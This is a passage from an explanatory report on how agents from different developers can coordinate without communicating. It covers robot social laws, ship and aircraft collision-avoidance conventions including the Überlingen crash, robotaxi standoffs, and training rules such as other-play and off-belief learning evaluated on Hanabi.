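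Shoham and Tennenholtz show the trade-off with robots on a square grid *n* cells wide, where two robots collide if they are in the same cell. These three laws all prevent collisions if every robot obeys.

| Law | What robots must be able to sense | Time to reach a destination |
|---|---|---|
| All robots follow one winding path through every cell | Nothing | Proportional to *n*² |
| All robots follow a large circuit, but choose their own shortest route across the middle | Nothing | Up to 4*n* |
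| Robots use a coarse network of one-way streets, with rules for junctions and for the blocks between them | Robots in neighbouring cells | About *t* + 2*n*, where *t* is the time needed on an empty grid |

On a grid 100 cells wide, a robot on the winding path may need almost 10,000 moves to reach the cell just behind it. The circuit cuts the maximum to 400, provided there are fewer robots than columns in the grid. The one-way streets are not much faster for distant destinations, and their guarantee holds only for a smaller number of robots, roughly proportional to the square root of *n*. However, they give a robot with several errands much more freedom to plan its route, and add almost nothing to the energy it uses on a long trip.

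The first law dictates every move, so it amounts to a complete plan. The third leaves most decisions to the individual programmers, who do not need to know one another's goals. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) extend this idea by looking for useful laws with as few restrictions as possible, so that an agent can change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that a proposed law is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The designers only need to solve the problem once, before deployment. It is also easier in some cases, for instance when there are few important states and the routes between them are short and predictable.

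The guarantees also depend on agents obeying the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what happens when some agents break them, and Tennenholtz (1998) points out that agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. A robot gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else keeps right, but it might gain by pushing ahead at a junction. The same problem arises on a larger scale with rules for aircraft, ships and cars.

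### Ordering conventions

A social law may still leave several equally good ways to act together. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) studies this problem in teams that share the same payoff and make a series of decisions. One solution is an ordering convention, in which the developers agree on an order for the agents and an order for their actions. Each agent then lists all the best joint actions, sorts them like words in a dictionary, and does its own part of the first one.

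Suppose two robots reach a narrow door. They collide if both go, but it is equally good for either robot to go first while the other waits. The convention ranks robot 1 before robot 2 and "go" before "wait". Robot 1's action is therefore the first "letter" of each joint action, so "go, wait" comes before "wait, go". Robot 1 goes through, and robot 2 can work out that it should wait.

The method becomes slow in large teams because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with ten possible actions each have ten billion combinations. In *Non-communicative multi-robot coordination in dynamic environments*, Kok, Spaan and Vlassis (2005) reduce the work by splitting the team's payoff into parts that each depend on only a few players. In their soccer team, the player who can reach the ball soonest becomes the active player, two others become possible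 receivers, and the rest move to their usual positions. The calculation then mostly involves three players instead of the whole team.

Without communication, the players cannot share this calculation, so each one does all of it, predicts what its teammates will do, and acts on the prediction. UvA Trilearn, the team that won the simulator league at RoboCup 2003, used a version of this method.

Kok and colleagues say that the players must agree on the order of their actions, but that each may eliminate players from the calculation in any order, since the elimination order affects only the calculation's speed. However, it also seems to affect which actions are chosen when two joint actions are exactly tied. At the narrow door, if each robot fixes its own action first and prefers "go" in a tie, both will go. The robots therefore need to agree on an order of robots as well as an order of actions.

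### What every agent needs to know

These methods work only if the agents make the same calculation from the same information, including the same model of the situation and its payoffs. Even a rounding error can make an ordering convention fail. If one agent rates two plans at exactly 10, it takes the first in the agreed order, but a partner that rates the first plan at 9.99 and the second at 10 takes the second. Developers could prevent this by giving both agents the same table of values. They could also reduce the risk by treating nearly equal plans as tied, though the agents may still disagree about which plans are close enough.

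The agents may also need distinct identities so that each knows its own role in the plan. Two copies of a model with the same instructions and the same view of the door cannot decide which is robot 1 unless somebody gives them different numbers or they choose roles at random.

The developers have to foresee the cases the agents might face. Strictly, a complete joint policy covers every sequence of observations an agent might make. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences after five steps. A soccer plan is shorter because it groups many sequences under general rules, but it can go wrong if a rule covers a case its writers did not think of.

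Lastly, all the agents involved must be able to see the triggers. In one of Stone and Veloso's experiments, the goalkeeper announced each change of formation only once, from the far end of the field, and fewer than half of the teammates heard it directly. The others learned of it from later messages. The whole team took 3.4 seconds on average to change, but almost 24 in the worst case. Without a channel for those later messages, the players who missed the announcement would have stayed in the old formation until something else prompted them to change.

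The score and the time are better triggers, but even clocks can disagree. In another experiment, players ignored a genuine message because the sender's clock was more than a second off. Kok and colleagues recommend assigning roles based only on what all the players involved can observe fairly well, such as whether the ball is far away.

When a plan has agents change their action in response to a signal, they can do worse if only one of them sees it than if neither does. For example, two robots have to deliver parts of the same order to one of two docks, and earn nothing if they go to different ones. Normally they use the east dock, which earns 10. When a warning lamp is on, the east dock earns only 6 and the west dock earns 10. Under the plan, they go west if they see the lamp lit and east otherwise. If only one robot sees it, they go to different docks and earn nothing, whereas they would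 have earned 6 if neither had seen it.

Suppose that each robot notices a lit lamp with probability *q*, independently of the other. While the lamp is on, the plan earns on average

10*q*² + 6(1 − *q*)².

This is more than 6 only if *q* is above 3/4. With a less visible lamp, the developers should leave it out of the plan and always send both robots east. If *q* is 1/2, for example, a plan that uses the lamp earns only 4 on average.

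The robots cannot correct this mistake on their own. If *q* is 1/2 and one robot sees the lamp, going west earns it 5 on average, because there is an even chance that its partner saw the lamp too. Going east would earn only 3. The robot should therefore follow the plan, even though both robots would do better if the plan had left out the lamp.

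## How have pre-agreed rules worked between machines from different makers?

One group of designers could write a plan for a whole soccer team, but ships, airliners and driverless cars have many makers, and two that meet for the first time may have only seconds to avoid each other. At sea and in the air, public authorities have set rules that every maker and operator must follow. Driverless cars are all subject to ordinary traffic laws, but these do not always specify which vehicle should go first.

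### Ships meeting head-on

The international collision regulations (COLREG) date from 1972, and NOAA, the US ocean agency, reproduces the current text in *Navigation Rules* (2026). Rule 14 covers two power-driven vessels that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses and risk colliding. Each must turn to starboard, its own right, so that they pass left side to left side. The rule is a convention, because turning left would work equally well if everyone did it. It works without communication or knowledge of who built or steers the other ship. Both ships make the same turn, so they don't need separate numbers or roles, unlike two robots at a narrow door.

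The hard part is deciding when the rule applies. If the other ship is slightly off to one side, the two may be crossing rather than meeting head-on, and each ship could classify the encounter differently. Under the crossing rule, the ship with the other on its right must keep out of the way, while the other holds its course and speed.

Rule 14 reduces this danger by requiring a ship in any doubt about whether a meeting is head-on to assume that it is, and so to turn right. That turn is usually compatible with what the other ship does. If the other ship also treats the meeting as head-on, it turns right too. If it treats the meeting as a crossing, it either holds its course or gives way, normally by turning right to pass behind.

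Other rules discourage turning left, which could cancel out another ship's right turn. A ship that was supposed to hold its course may act if the other fails to give way, but should avoid turning left for a vessel on its left side. In fog, a ship that detects another ahead by radar alone should also avoid turning left, unless it is overtaking. Ships that read a situation differently will therefore often still make compatible moves, unlike the two robots with the warning lamp.

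Ships must also act early and change course or speed enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. A series of small changes would be harder to detect.

The version for US inland waters adds "unless otherwise agreed" to the head-on rule, so ships turn right unless they have agreed on something else. On some rivers, a vessel travelling downstream with the current has the right of way and must use signals to propose how to pass.

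### What autonomous ships must do

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a target of 2030 for adopting a binding version, which would enter into force in 2032.

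Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), an autonomous ship's navigation system should be able to avoid collisions in accordance with COLREG. The code has no separate convention for meetings between autonomous ships, so an autonomous ship should turn right for another autonomous ship just as it would for a crewed one. With a separate rule, each ship would first have had to find out whether the other had a crew.

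To follow Rule 14, the system has to detect the other vessel, judge its course and the risk of collision, and turn in good time. It must also check that the turn does not create an intolerable risk to other ships. If a ship loses the link to its remote operations centre, it may have to enter a "fallback state", which the code defines only as a predefined state for when a ship cannot stay within its operating limits. One maker's ship might stop while another's held its course, so other vessels could not predict what a ship would do just from knowing it was in a fallback state.

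Some of the collision regulations are hard to turn into software. Rule 2 allows ships to depart from the rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. It also holds them to "the ordinary practice of seamen". Human officers learn what this means from experience, but two programmers might interpret it differently.

It is also unclear when an autonomous ship has another vessel "in sight", a condition for applying Rule 14. Marine Link, a shipping news site, notes that US courts have required observation by the human eye and have not accepted radar. Whether an infrared camera counts is unsettled. The answer matters most in poor visibility, because the ships' duties depend on it. When ships are crossing in sight of each other, one must hold its course, but when ships detect each other only by radar, both must act if there is a risk of collision. If one maker counts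 a camera image as sight and another doesn't, one ship may turn or slow down when the other expects it to keep going, even if both perceive each other perfectly.

This problem is still mostly theoretical. The International Maritime Organization says the number of crewless and remotely operated ships is limited, so there is little evidence on how different makers' systems behave when their ships meet.

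### How TCAS gives aircraft opposite manoeuvres

When two airliners are on a collision course, one should normally climb while the other descends, so a rule that gives both the same instruction would not work. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) assigns these different roles over a data link. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's booklet on TCAS, designers in the 1950s and 1960s tried systems that did not cooperate with each other, but these proved impractical, partly because compatible manoeuvres required a reliable link between the aircraft.

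TCAS II, the version on large airliners, works as follows:

1. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude.
2. It estimates the time until the closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds.
3. If there is a threat, it first alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".
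4. Before choosing a direction, it checks for a message from the other aircraft. If it has received one, it normally chooses the opposite direction. If not, it chooses from the positions and movements of the two aircraft.
5. It then sends its own message once a second until the advisory ends.

When one aircraft's system selects a climb, it sends a message that limits the other aircraft to descending. The other system then selects how fast to descend. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier, and the second adapts to its choice.

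Occasionally both systems detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. A fixed rule then makes the aircraft with the higher Mode S address, an identification number in its transponder, reverse its choice. This resembles an ordering convention, but the systems use it only as a last resort. If the higher address always had to descend, the rule could send the upper aircraft down through the path of the lower one. TCAS can usually choose a better manoeuvre by assessing the situation first.

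The convention works across makers because their equipment follows a common technical standard. In early trials, United Airlines flew units from Bendix-King and Northwest flew units from Honeywell. Different versions can also work together. Since version 7.0, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse both manoeuvres if the situation changes, and the other aircraft will follow even if it has an older version. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires a newer system, ACAS X, to remain fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1.

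The FAA cites safety studies estimating that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. The studies also found that the system causes a few dangerous encounters itself. TCAS depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots acting as its design assumes.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident bureau, the BFU, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The aircraft had been approaching each other at right angles at about 36,000 feet. Their onboard collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, issued correctly coordinated instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. But the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed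 the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The mismatch continued, according to the timeline in the BFU report. Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew received an instruction to descend faster. Nine seconds later, they told the controller that they were making a TCAS descent. With eight seconds left, the Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

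The two aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it at the time of the actual collision. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have been above the Boeing. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The crews therefore needed a second convention for which instruction takes precedence.

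When two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, pilots had no clear international rule for what to do if TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, contradicted an air traffic controller. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but that the international rules were silent. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, found that the regulations and operating instructions were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", as quoted by Aviation Safety Network. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ambiguous international rules in different ways. A crew could therefore follow its own instructions and still act incompatibly with the other crew.

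The BFU blamed both the missing or ambiguous rule and the Swiss air traffic service, which for years had let one controller work alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had already nearly collided in similar circumstances. According to the FAA, pilots in both cases manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction.

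Under FAA guidance, pilots should now follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep safely apart from it. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not contradict the advisory. This rule matters because controllers may not know which advisory TCAS has issued.

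Engineers also changed the software, which had relied too heavily on both aircraft following the convention. Version 7.0 could reverse its instructions, but it did not do so reliably when two aircraft were close in altitude and moving in the same vertical direction because one pilot had ignored the advisory. Version 7.1, approved in 2008, detects this pattern and can reverse the manoeuvres. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* examined more than eight million simulated encounters, partly to see how the new logic performed when one pilot ignored TCAS.

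### Standoffs between driverless cars

In October 2026 pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed driverless taxis from three companies blocking one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff caught on video, after earlier ones between two cars. A Waymo and a Zoox had met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab was also stuck. The fullest description, 凤凰网's Chinese news item *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), says that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, but repeated attempts failed to clear the road.

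The report attributes the standoff to a missing rule, because the companies' systems work independently and have no way to negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but the reporter inferred it from a video. The Waymo and the Cybercab seem to have chosen compatible roles at least briefly, since one advanced and the other backed up. The cars may also have lacked space, or one may have misjudged the gap. The video doesn't show which explanation is right, though the companies' driving records could.

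Such encounters are also very new. Austin was then the only city where all three services operated, and Tesla had opened its Cybercab service there to the public only on 4 September. A few videos cannot show how often cars from different companies get stuck, because people rarely film encounters that go smoothly.

Another Austin incident had a different cause. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab trapped between two Waymos. The lane rule already existed, but the Waymo didn't follow it. It is unclear whether the Waymo misperceived the road or planned its turn badly.

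Cars from a single company can also get stuck. Hayler and colleagues note that Waymo's deployed cars have had trouble breaking ties, and they test the same problem with language models in a simulated narrow tunnel. A single company can give its whole fleet a tie-breaking rule and number its cars, but rival companies would have to agree on the rule and the numbering.

Sharing a rule does not help cars if the rule leaves them stuck. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos in San Francisco that queued behind a van that had apparently stopped in its lane. A double solid line kept them from passing. The cars all followed the same rule, but it needed an exception for a blocked lane. The regulations for preventing collisions at sea have a broad exception for immediate danger, though it would not cover a mere delay.

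In other cases the cause is unknown. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two Waymos that stayed at a traffic light for 50 minutes, possibly because of a technical fault rather than a failure to coordinate. More such cases are likely as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were operating in 15 US cities by August 2026 and kept meeting situations they had no programmed response to.

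A rule for narrow streets could require the car closer to a passing place to reverse. Both cars would have to measure the distances the same way, and they would need a way to break ties. They could compare licence plates, much as TCAS compares addresses, if each could read the other's plate. With three cars, the rule would also have to prevent one from backing into another.

### Standards for software agents

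The best-known standards for software agents mainly specify how to exchange messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in late 2024, connects AI models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers describe their abilities and assign tasks to one another. Neither protocol's 2025 versions include a general rule for how agents coordinate when they cannot communicate.

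The new shipping code includes pre-agreed rules for agents in one setting, ships meeting at sea. It defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, and it adopts the collision regulations, including the right turn in a head-on meeting. Those regulations can be specific because ships meet in a limited number of ways. A general standard for software agents would have to cover much more varied situations, from editing the same file to buying the last item in stock.

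### Limits from competition law

Rival developers also need to consider competition law when they agree on how their systems will behave. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they meet conditions for an exemption. A rule about which car reverses is unlikely to raise legal problems if it is limited to safety, but technical agreements can still be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Car makers might be free to agree on a signal for giving way, but not on a limit to how well their cars handle narrow streets. EU guidance is more favourable to standards when any interested firm can help write them, the process is transparent, adoption is voluntary, and access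 is on fair terms. Developers would also have to keep prices and commercial plans out of the discussions.

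## Can developers agree on a training rule instead of a plan?

Authorities could make a rule that ships turn right when they meet head-on because they knew such meetings would happen. Developers cannot write such a rule for situations that nobody has thought of, but they could agree on a training rule, a general method for producing agents, and each run it separately. Hu and colleagues proposed that developers choose a training rule called other-play. Researchers have since proposed several alternatives, which need different inputs and fail on different problems.

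### Other-play

Other-play is self-play with one change. During training, the agent's partner uses the same policy under a random relabelling, such as one that swaps red and blue. The relabellings are the symmetries of the problem. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a one-to-one relabelling φ of the states, actions and observations that meets three conditions for every state *s*, joint action *a*, next state *s*′ and observation *o*:

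- *P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), so the chances of moving between states stay the same;
- *R*(φ(*s*′), φ(*a*), φ(*s*)) = *R*(*s*′, *a*, *s*), so the rewards stay the same;
- *O*(φ(*o*) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*), so each agent's chances of seeing things stay the same.

Suppose a robot has to reach the middle of a square room. Swapping left and right on both the map and the controls leaves the problem unchanged. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 symmetries, including the one that changes nothing.

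A relabelling also turns one policy into another. If a policy π plays its second card after a red hint, and φ swaps red and blue, then φ(π) plays its second card after a blue hint. For two players, other-play looks for the joint policy that maximises

E_φ [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where E_φ is the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely.

In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine better levers and leave the odd one in place. An agent that always pulls lever 3 therefore trains with a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and earns 1/9 on average. An agent that pulls the odd lever has a partner that does the same, and earns 0.9. Other-play would thus train agents to pull the odd lever even if its reward were only 0.12.

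Agents trained this way can also use what happens during a game. Muglich and colleagues describe a game with three identical levers and two rounds, in which the players earn 1 for each match and see each other's first choice. The best strategy is to choose at random in the first round. If the players match, they repeat their choice, and if not, they both switch to the lever that neither has pulled. They always match in the second round, so they earn 4/3 on average. Shuffling the levers doesn't affect this strategy, so agents can learn it through other-play.

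### The argument for other-play

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best rule for both developers. Their proof works as follows:

1. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score. The other-play score is therefore the same as the average score when each player's labels are shuffled independently: E_φ [ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ] = E_φ,ψ [ *J*(φ(π₁), ψ(π₂)) ].
2. If the problem description contains no labels, a training rule cannot favour one relabelling over another. A rule that can produce "pull lever 3" is equally likely to produce "pull lever 7". Developers who run the rule separately therefore get independently shuffled policies, and their expected cross-play score is the right-hand side of the equation.
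3. Other-play maximises this score, so no other shared rule can do better. One developer also cannot gain by switching to a different rule while the other keeps using other-play.

The second step is the most questionable, because if both developers number the levers the same way, they can agree to take the lowest number and earn 1, which beats other-play. The argument also assumes that the developers know all the symmetries and that the best policies differ only by a relabelling, which is false for some problems.

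The best rule for a problem without labels can still give poor results. If two robots on a collision course must each swerve left or right, and nothing distinguishes the two directions, they will crash half the time under other-play. Ships avoid this because they follow a rule that arbitrarily specifies which way to turn.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a card game with the same difficulty. Two players have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately picks one of five cards. They earn 1 if they pick the same card. Other-play prevents private habits such as "always pick green", but it gives the players no other way to choose, so without further information they match only one time in five.

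Benintendi and colleagues therefore show each agent which parts of the scene its partner's neural network is attending to, and train the agents to focus on the same objects. This improved cross-play in the card game, a foraging game and one OvercookedV2 kitchen. However, sharing this information amounts to communication. Agents that cannot communicate could use the method only if they could observe each other's focus another way, such as by seeing where a partner's camera is pointing.

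### Results of other-play

Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi by shuffling the colours separately for each player in every training game. They also combined other-play with an auxiliary task, predicting which cards are playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
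| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points on its own and by more than four when added to the auxiliary task, with almost no loss in self-play. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks developed a wider range of strategies and did worse with each other.

Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every private code. One agent trained with other-play took any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is arbitrary, but relabelling the colours doesn't change it, so other-play doesn't discourage it.

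The agent that averaged 15.75 points with members of a board game club was trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. It scored higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the two agents differed in other training details, so other-play may not account for the whole improvement.

The benefit of other-play varies with the underlying algorithm and the game. When Muglich and colleagues added it to independent PPO, the cross-play score in Hanabi rose only from 4.02 to 8.61, even though the agents trained with all 120 colour symmetries. In OvercookedV2, according to figures compiled by Chirra and colleagues, agents trained with other-play averaged 47 and 62 in the two Demo Cook kitchens but between −11 and 4 in the other four, about what they would score by doing nothing.

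### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on breaking a symmetry. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) deals with a wider range of conventions by changing how an agent interprets its partner's actions. The agent treats every past action as if a fixed reference policy, usually a random one, had chosen it. A random player is just as likely to give a red hint when the red card is useless as when it is playable, so the agent learns only that the card is red.

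For each decision, the method works as follows:

1. Work out which hidden situations fit the agent's observations, and how likely each would be if the reference policy had made all the earlier moves.
2. For each available action, calculate the average reward across those situations, assuming that all players follow the new policy from now on.
3. Choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(*value* / *T*), where *T* is a small number fixed beforehand. The smaller *T* is, the more reliably the agent takes the best action.

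Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces the same new policy from a given reference policy and value of *T*. At the last move of the game, the value of each action depends only on the rules and the reference policy. At the move before that, it also depends on the last move, which is already settled, and so on back to the beginning. Developers who agree on the reference policy and *T* should therefore end up with the same agent, apart from errors in training.

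A small game illustrates the difference from self-play. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can take 0.5 points instead of guessing.

In self-play, Alice and Bob learn to use the light as a code. In about half the training runs "on" means cat, and in the rest it means dog, so paired agents from different runs earn either 10 or −10.

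In off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would have been equally likely to use it for either animal. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice does best by removing the barrier, after which Bob guesses correctly and they earn 5. Agents trained separately this way also earn 5 when paired.

The assumption that future moves will be sensible is essential here. If Alice expected Bob to keep acting at random, she would end the game for 1, because he might guess wrong even with the barrier gone. The first level of k-level reasoning, a related method, works this way. Each level learns to play with the level below, starting from a random player.

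The policy produced by off-belief learning can serve as the reference policy for another round. At level 2, an agent assumes its partner's moves come from a level 1 player, who makes useful moves and shares useful facts. If the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner knows of a problem with it. Conventions therefore come back gradually, and in the same way in every training run. Hu and colleagues trained four levels in two-player Hanabi.

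| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Level 1 agents scored almost 21 points without any conventions. In more than 60% of cases, they knew both the colour and the rank of a card before they played it. The conventions that stronger agents use add only three or four points, but a clash between conventions can lower the score by more than 20.

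Off-belief learning has two main practical drawbacks. It needs a simulator, because training sets up imagined situations and plays them forward. This is easy for a card game but much harder for city traffic. The uniqueness result holds only when players take turns. If they act simultaneously, the developers can treat the game as if one player moved first and the other could not see the move, but they have to agree on who goes first because the order can change the result.

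Even then, off-belief learning does badly in the lever game. The second player to move assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each better lever is then worth 0.1 on average and the odd one 0.09, so the second player chooses randomly among the nine better levers. The first player's best reply is also to choose among those nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. Muglich and colleagues note that off-belief learning also leads both players to choose at random in the game with three levers and two rounds. They would earn 2/3 on average, half as much as with other-play.

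### Learning the symmetries

Other-play depends on a list of the problem's symmetries, which can be hard to find when the problem is large. Muglich and colleagues have agents learn a broader set of relabellings, called expected return symmetries. Such a relabelling turns every policy with the best self-play score into another policy with that score, but it may change the problem itself.

For example, suppose two players can coordinate on either of two actions. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives the same reward one step later. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry. But the total reward is the same, so separate training runs could settle on different actions. Agents need protection against this mismatch too.

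The definition uses policies that try every action at least occasionally, and better actions more often. Without this condition, a relabelling could be arbitrary in situations that good players never reach, and so could scramble the agents' responses to an unexpected move.

In Hanabi, each simulated developer carried out these steps separately:

1. Train six agents in self-play and then stop changing them.
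2. Pick a pair of actions to swap, and train a neural network to relabel the agents' observations so that they still score well after the swap.
3. Repeat this for 64 pairs of actions, and keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
4. Train five new agents with other-play, using these relabellings as the symmetries, and deploy the one with the highest score.

The resulting agents averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for other-play with the 120 true colour symmetries and 4.02 for ordinary self-play. Agents from all three methods scored close to 24 when playing with their own training partners. Learning the relabellings from experience worked much better in cross-play than supplying the correct symmetries, presumably because many of the agents' conventions had nothing to do with colour.

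The results in OvercookedV2 were less impressive. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, which is still less than one correct dish per episode, while the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents became much worse at cooking with their own partners.

Muglich and colleagues add that the method depends heavily on the agents used to learn the relabellings. If six self-play agents happen to share a habit, the relabellings may not protect against partners with a different one.

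### Adding randomness during training

Private conventions form because ordinary training amplifies small accidental preferences. Forkel and colleagues counteract this by rewarding agents for keeping their choices random. The bonus is a coefficient α multiplied by the agent's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each action. Entropy is zero when an agent is certain to take one action, and highest when all its actions are equally likely.

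The game with the safe fallback shows how this works. The players earn 2 if they match on action 1 or on action 2, lose 2 if one picks action 1 and the other action 2, and earn 1 if either picks action 3. As before, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the partner picks actions 1 and 2. Action 1 then earns 1 + *p* − 3*q* on average, action 2 earns 1 + *q* − 3*p*, and action 3 earns 1. With the bonus, training settles where the probability of each action is proportional to exp(*average payoff* / α). When both players use the same probabilities, this means that

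*p* / *q* = exp(4(*p* − *q*) / α).

When α is small, a slight preference for action 1 reinforces itself, just as in ordinary self-play. When α is large enough, the only solution is *p* = *q*. Actions 1 and 2 then each earn 1 − 2*p*, less than the 1 that action 3 earns, so action 3 becomes the most likely choice.

Forkel and colleagues found that this change happens when α is between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, the formula gives actions 1 and 2 a probability of about 28% each, and action 3 about 44%. The players still act quite randomly and earn only about 0.69 on average. After training, the developers can make each player always take its most likely action, a step called greedification. Both players then always pick action 3 and earn 1, the best they can do without an arbitrary choice between actions 1 and 2.

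Forkel and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every Dec-POMDP. The theorem assumes that a policy consists of a separate adjustable number for each action after each possible history. There is then a finite threshold for α, above which:

- there is exactly one policy at which training comes to rest;
- none of the problem's symmetries changes this policy;
- training reaches it from any starting point.

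The theorem covers an idealised form of training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered realistic training, with larger steps and noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still think the result holds for realistic training. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, so the method has to be tested on them experimentally.

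The theorem applies when the bonus rewards randomness only in the current decision. A common alternative also rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. Suppose that, in the game above, a match on action 1 or 2 led to another round with ten equivalent actions. The alternative bonus would then encourage agents to settle on action 1 or 2, and a larger α would make the problem worse.

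In Hanabi, the method worked extremely well. The table shows the scores after greedification.

| Players | Self-play / cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play / cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

The higher value of α was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. With two players, agents trained with different values of α also worked well together if the values were high and fairly close, so developers would not need to agree on an exact value. But they might need to agree on the type of network, because agents without memory of earlier turns needed a much higher α to become compatible.

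In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Greedification didn't help, because the most likely actions were also poor. A more moderate bonus partly narrowed the gap. In figures compiled by Chirra and colleagues for the nine-card version, the cross-play score rose from 1.6 to 4.1 while the self-play score stayed at 7.5.

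A variation on the cat and dog game shows why high randomness can keep agents from learning the best policy. Suppose removing the barrier reduces the reward by 8, so Alice and Bob earn 2 if he then guesses correctly. Ending the game earns 1, so removing the barrier is better only if Bob is almost certain to guess correctly. With a large α, he makes too many mistakes during training, so Alice learns to end the game. Greedification makes Bob reliable after training, but Alice still ends the game.

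The lever game has the same problem. While both players are choosing almost at random, each of the nine better levers earns slightly more than the odd one, so the odd lever becomes the least likely choice. After greedification, the players choose among the nine better levers and earn 0.11 on average.

### What each rule requires

| Training rule | What developers need | Lever game | Hanabi, two players | Yokai, nine cards |
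|---|---|---|---|---|
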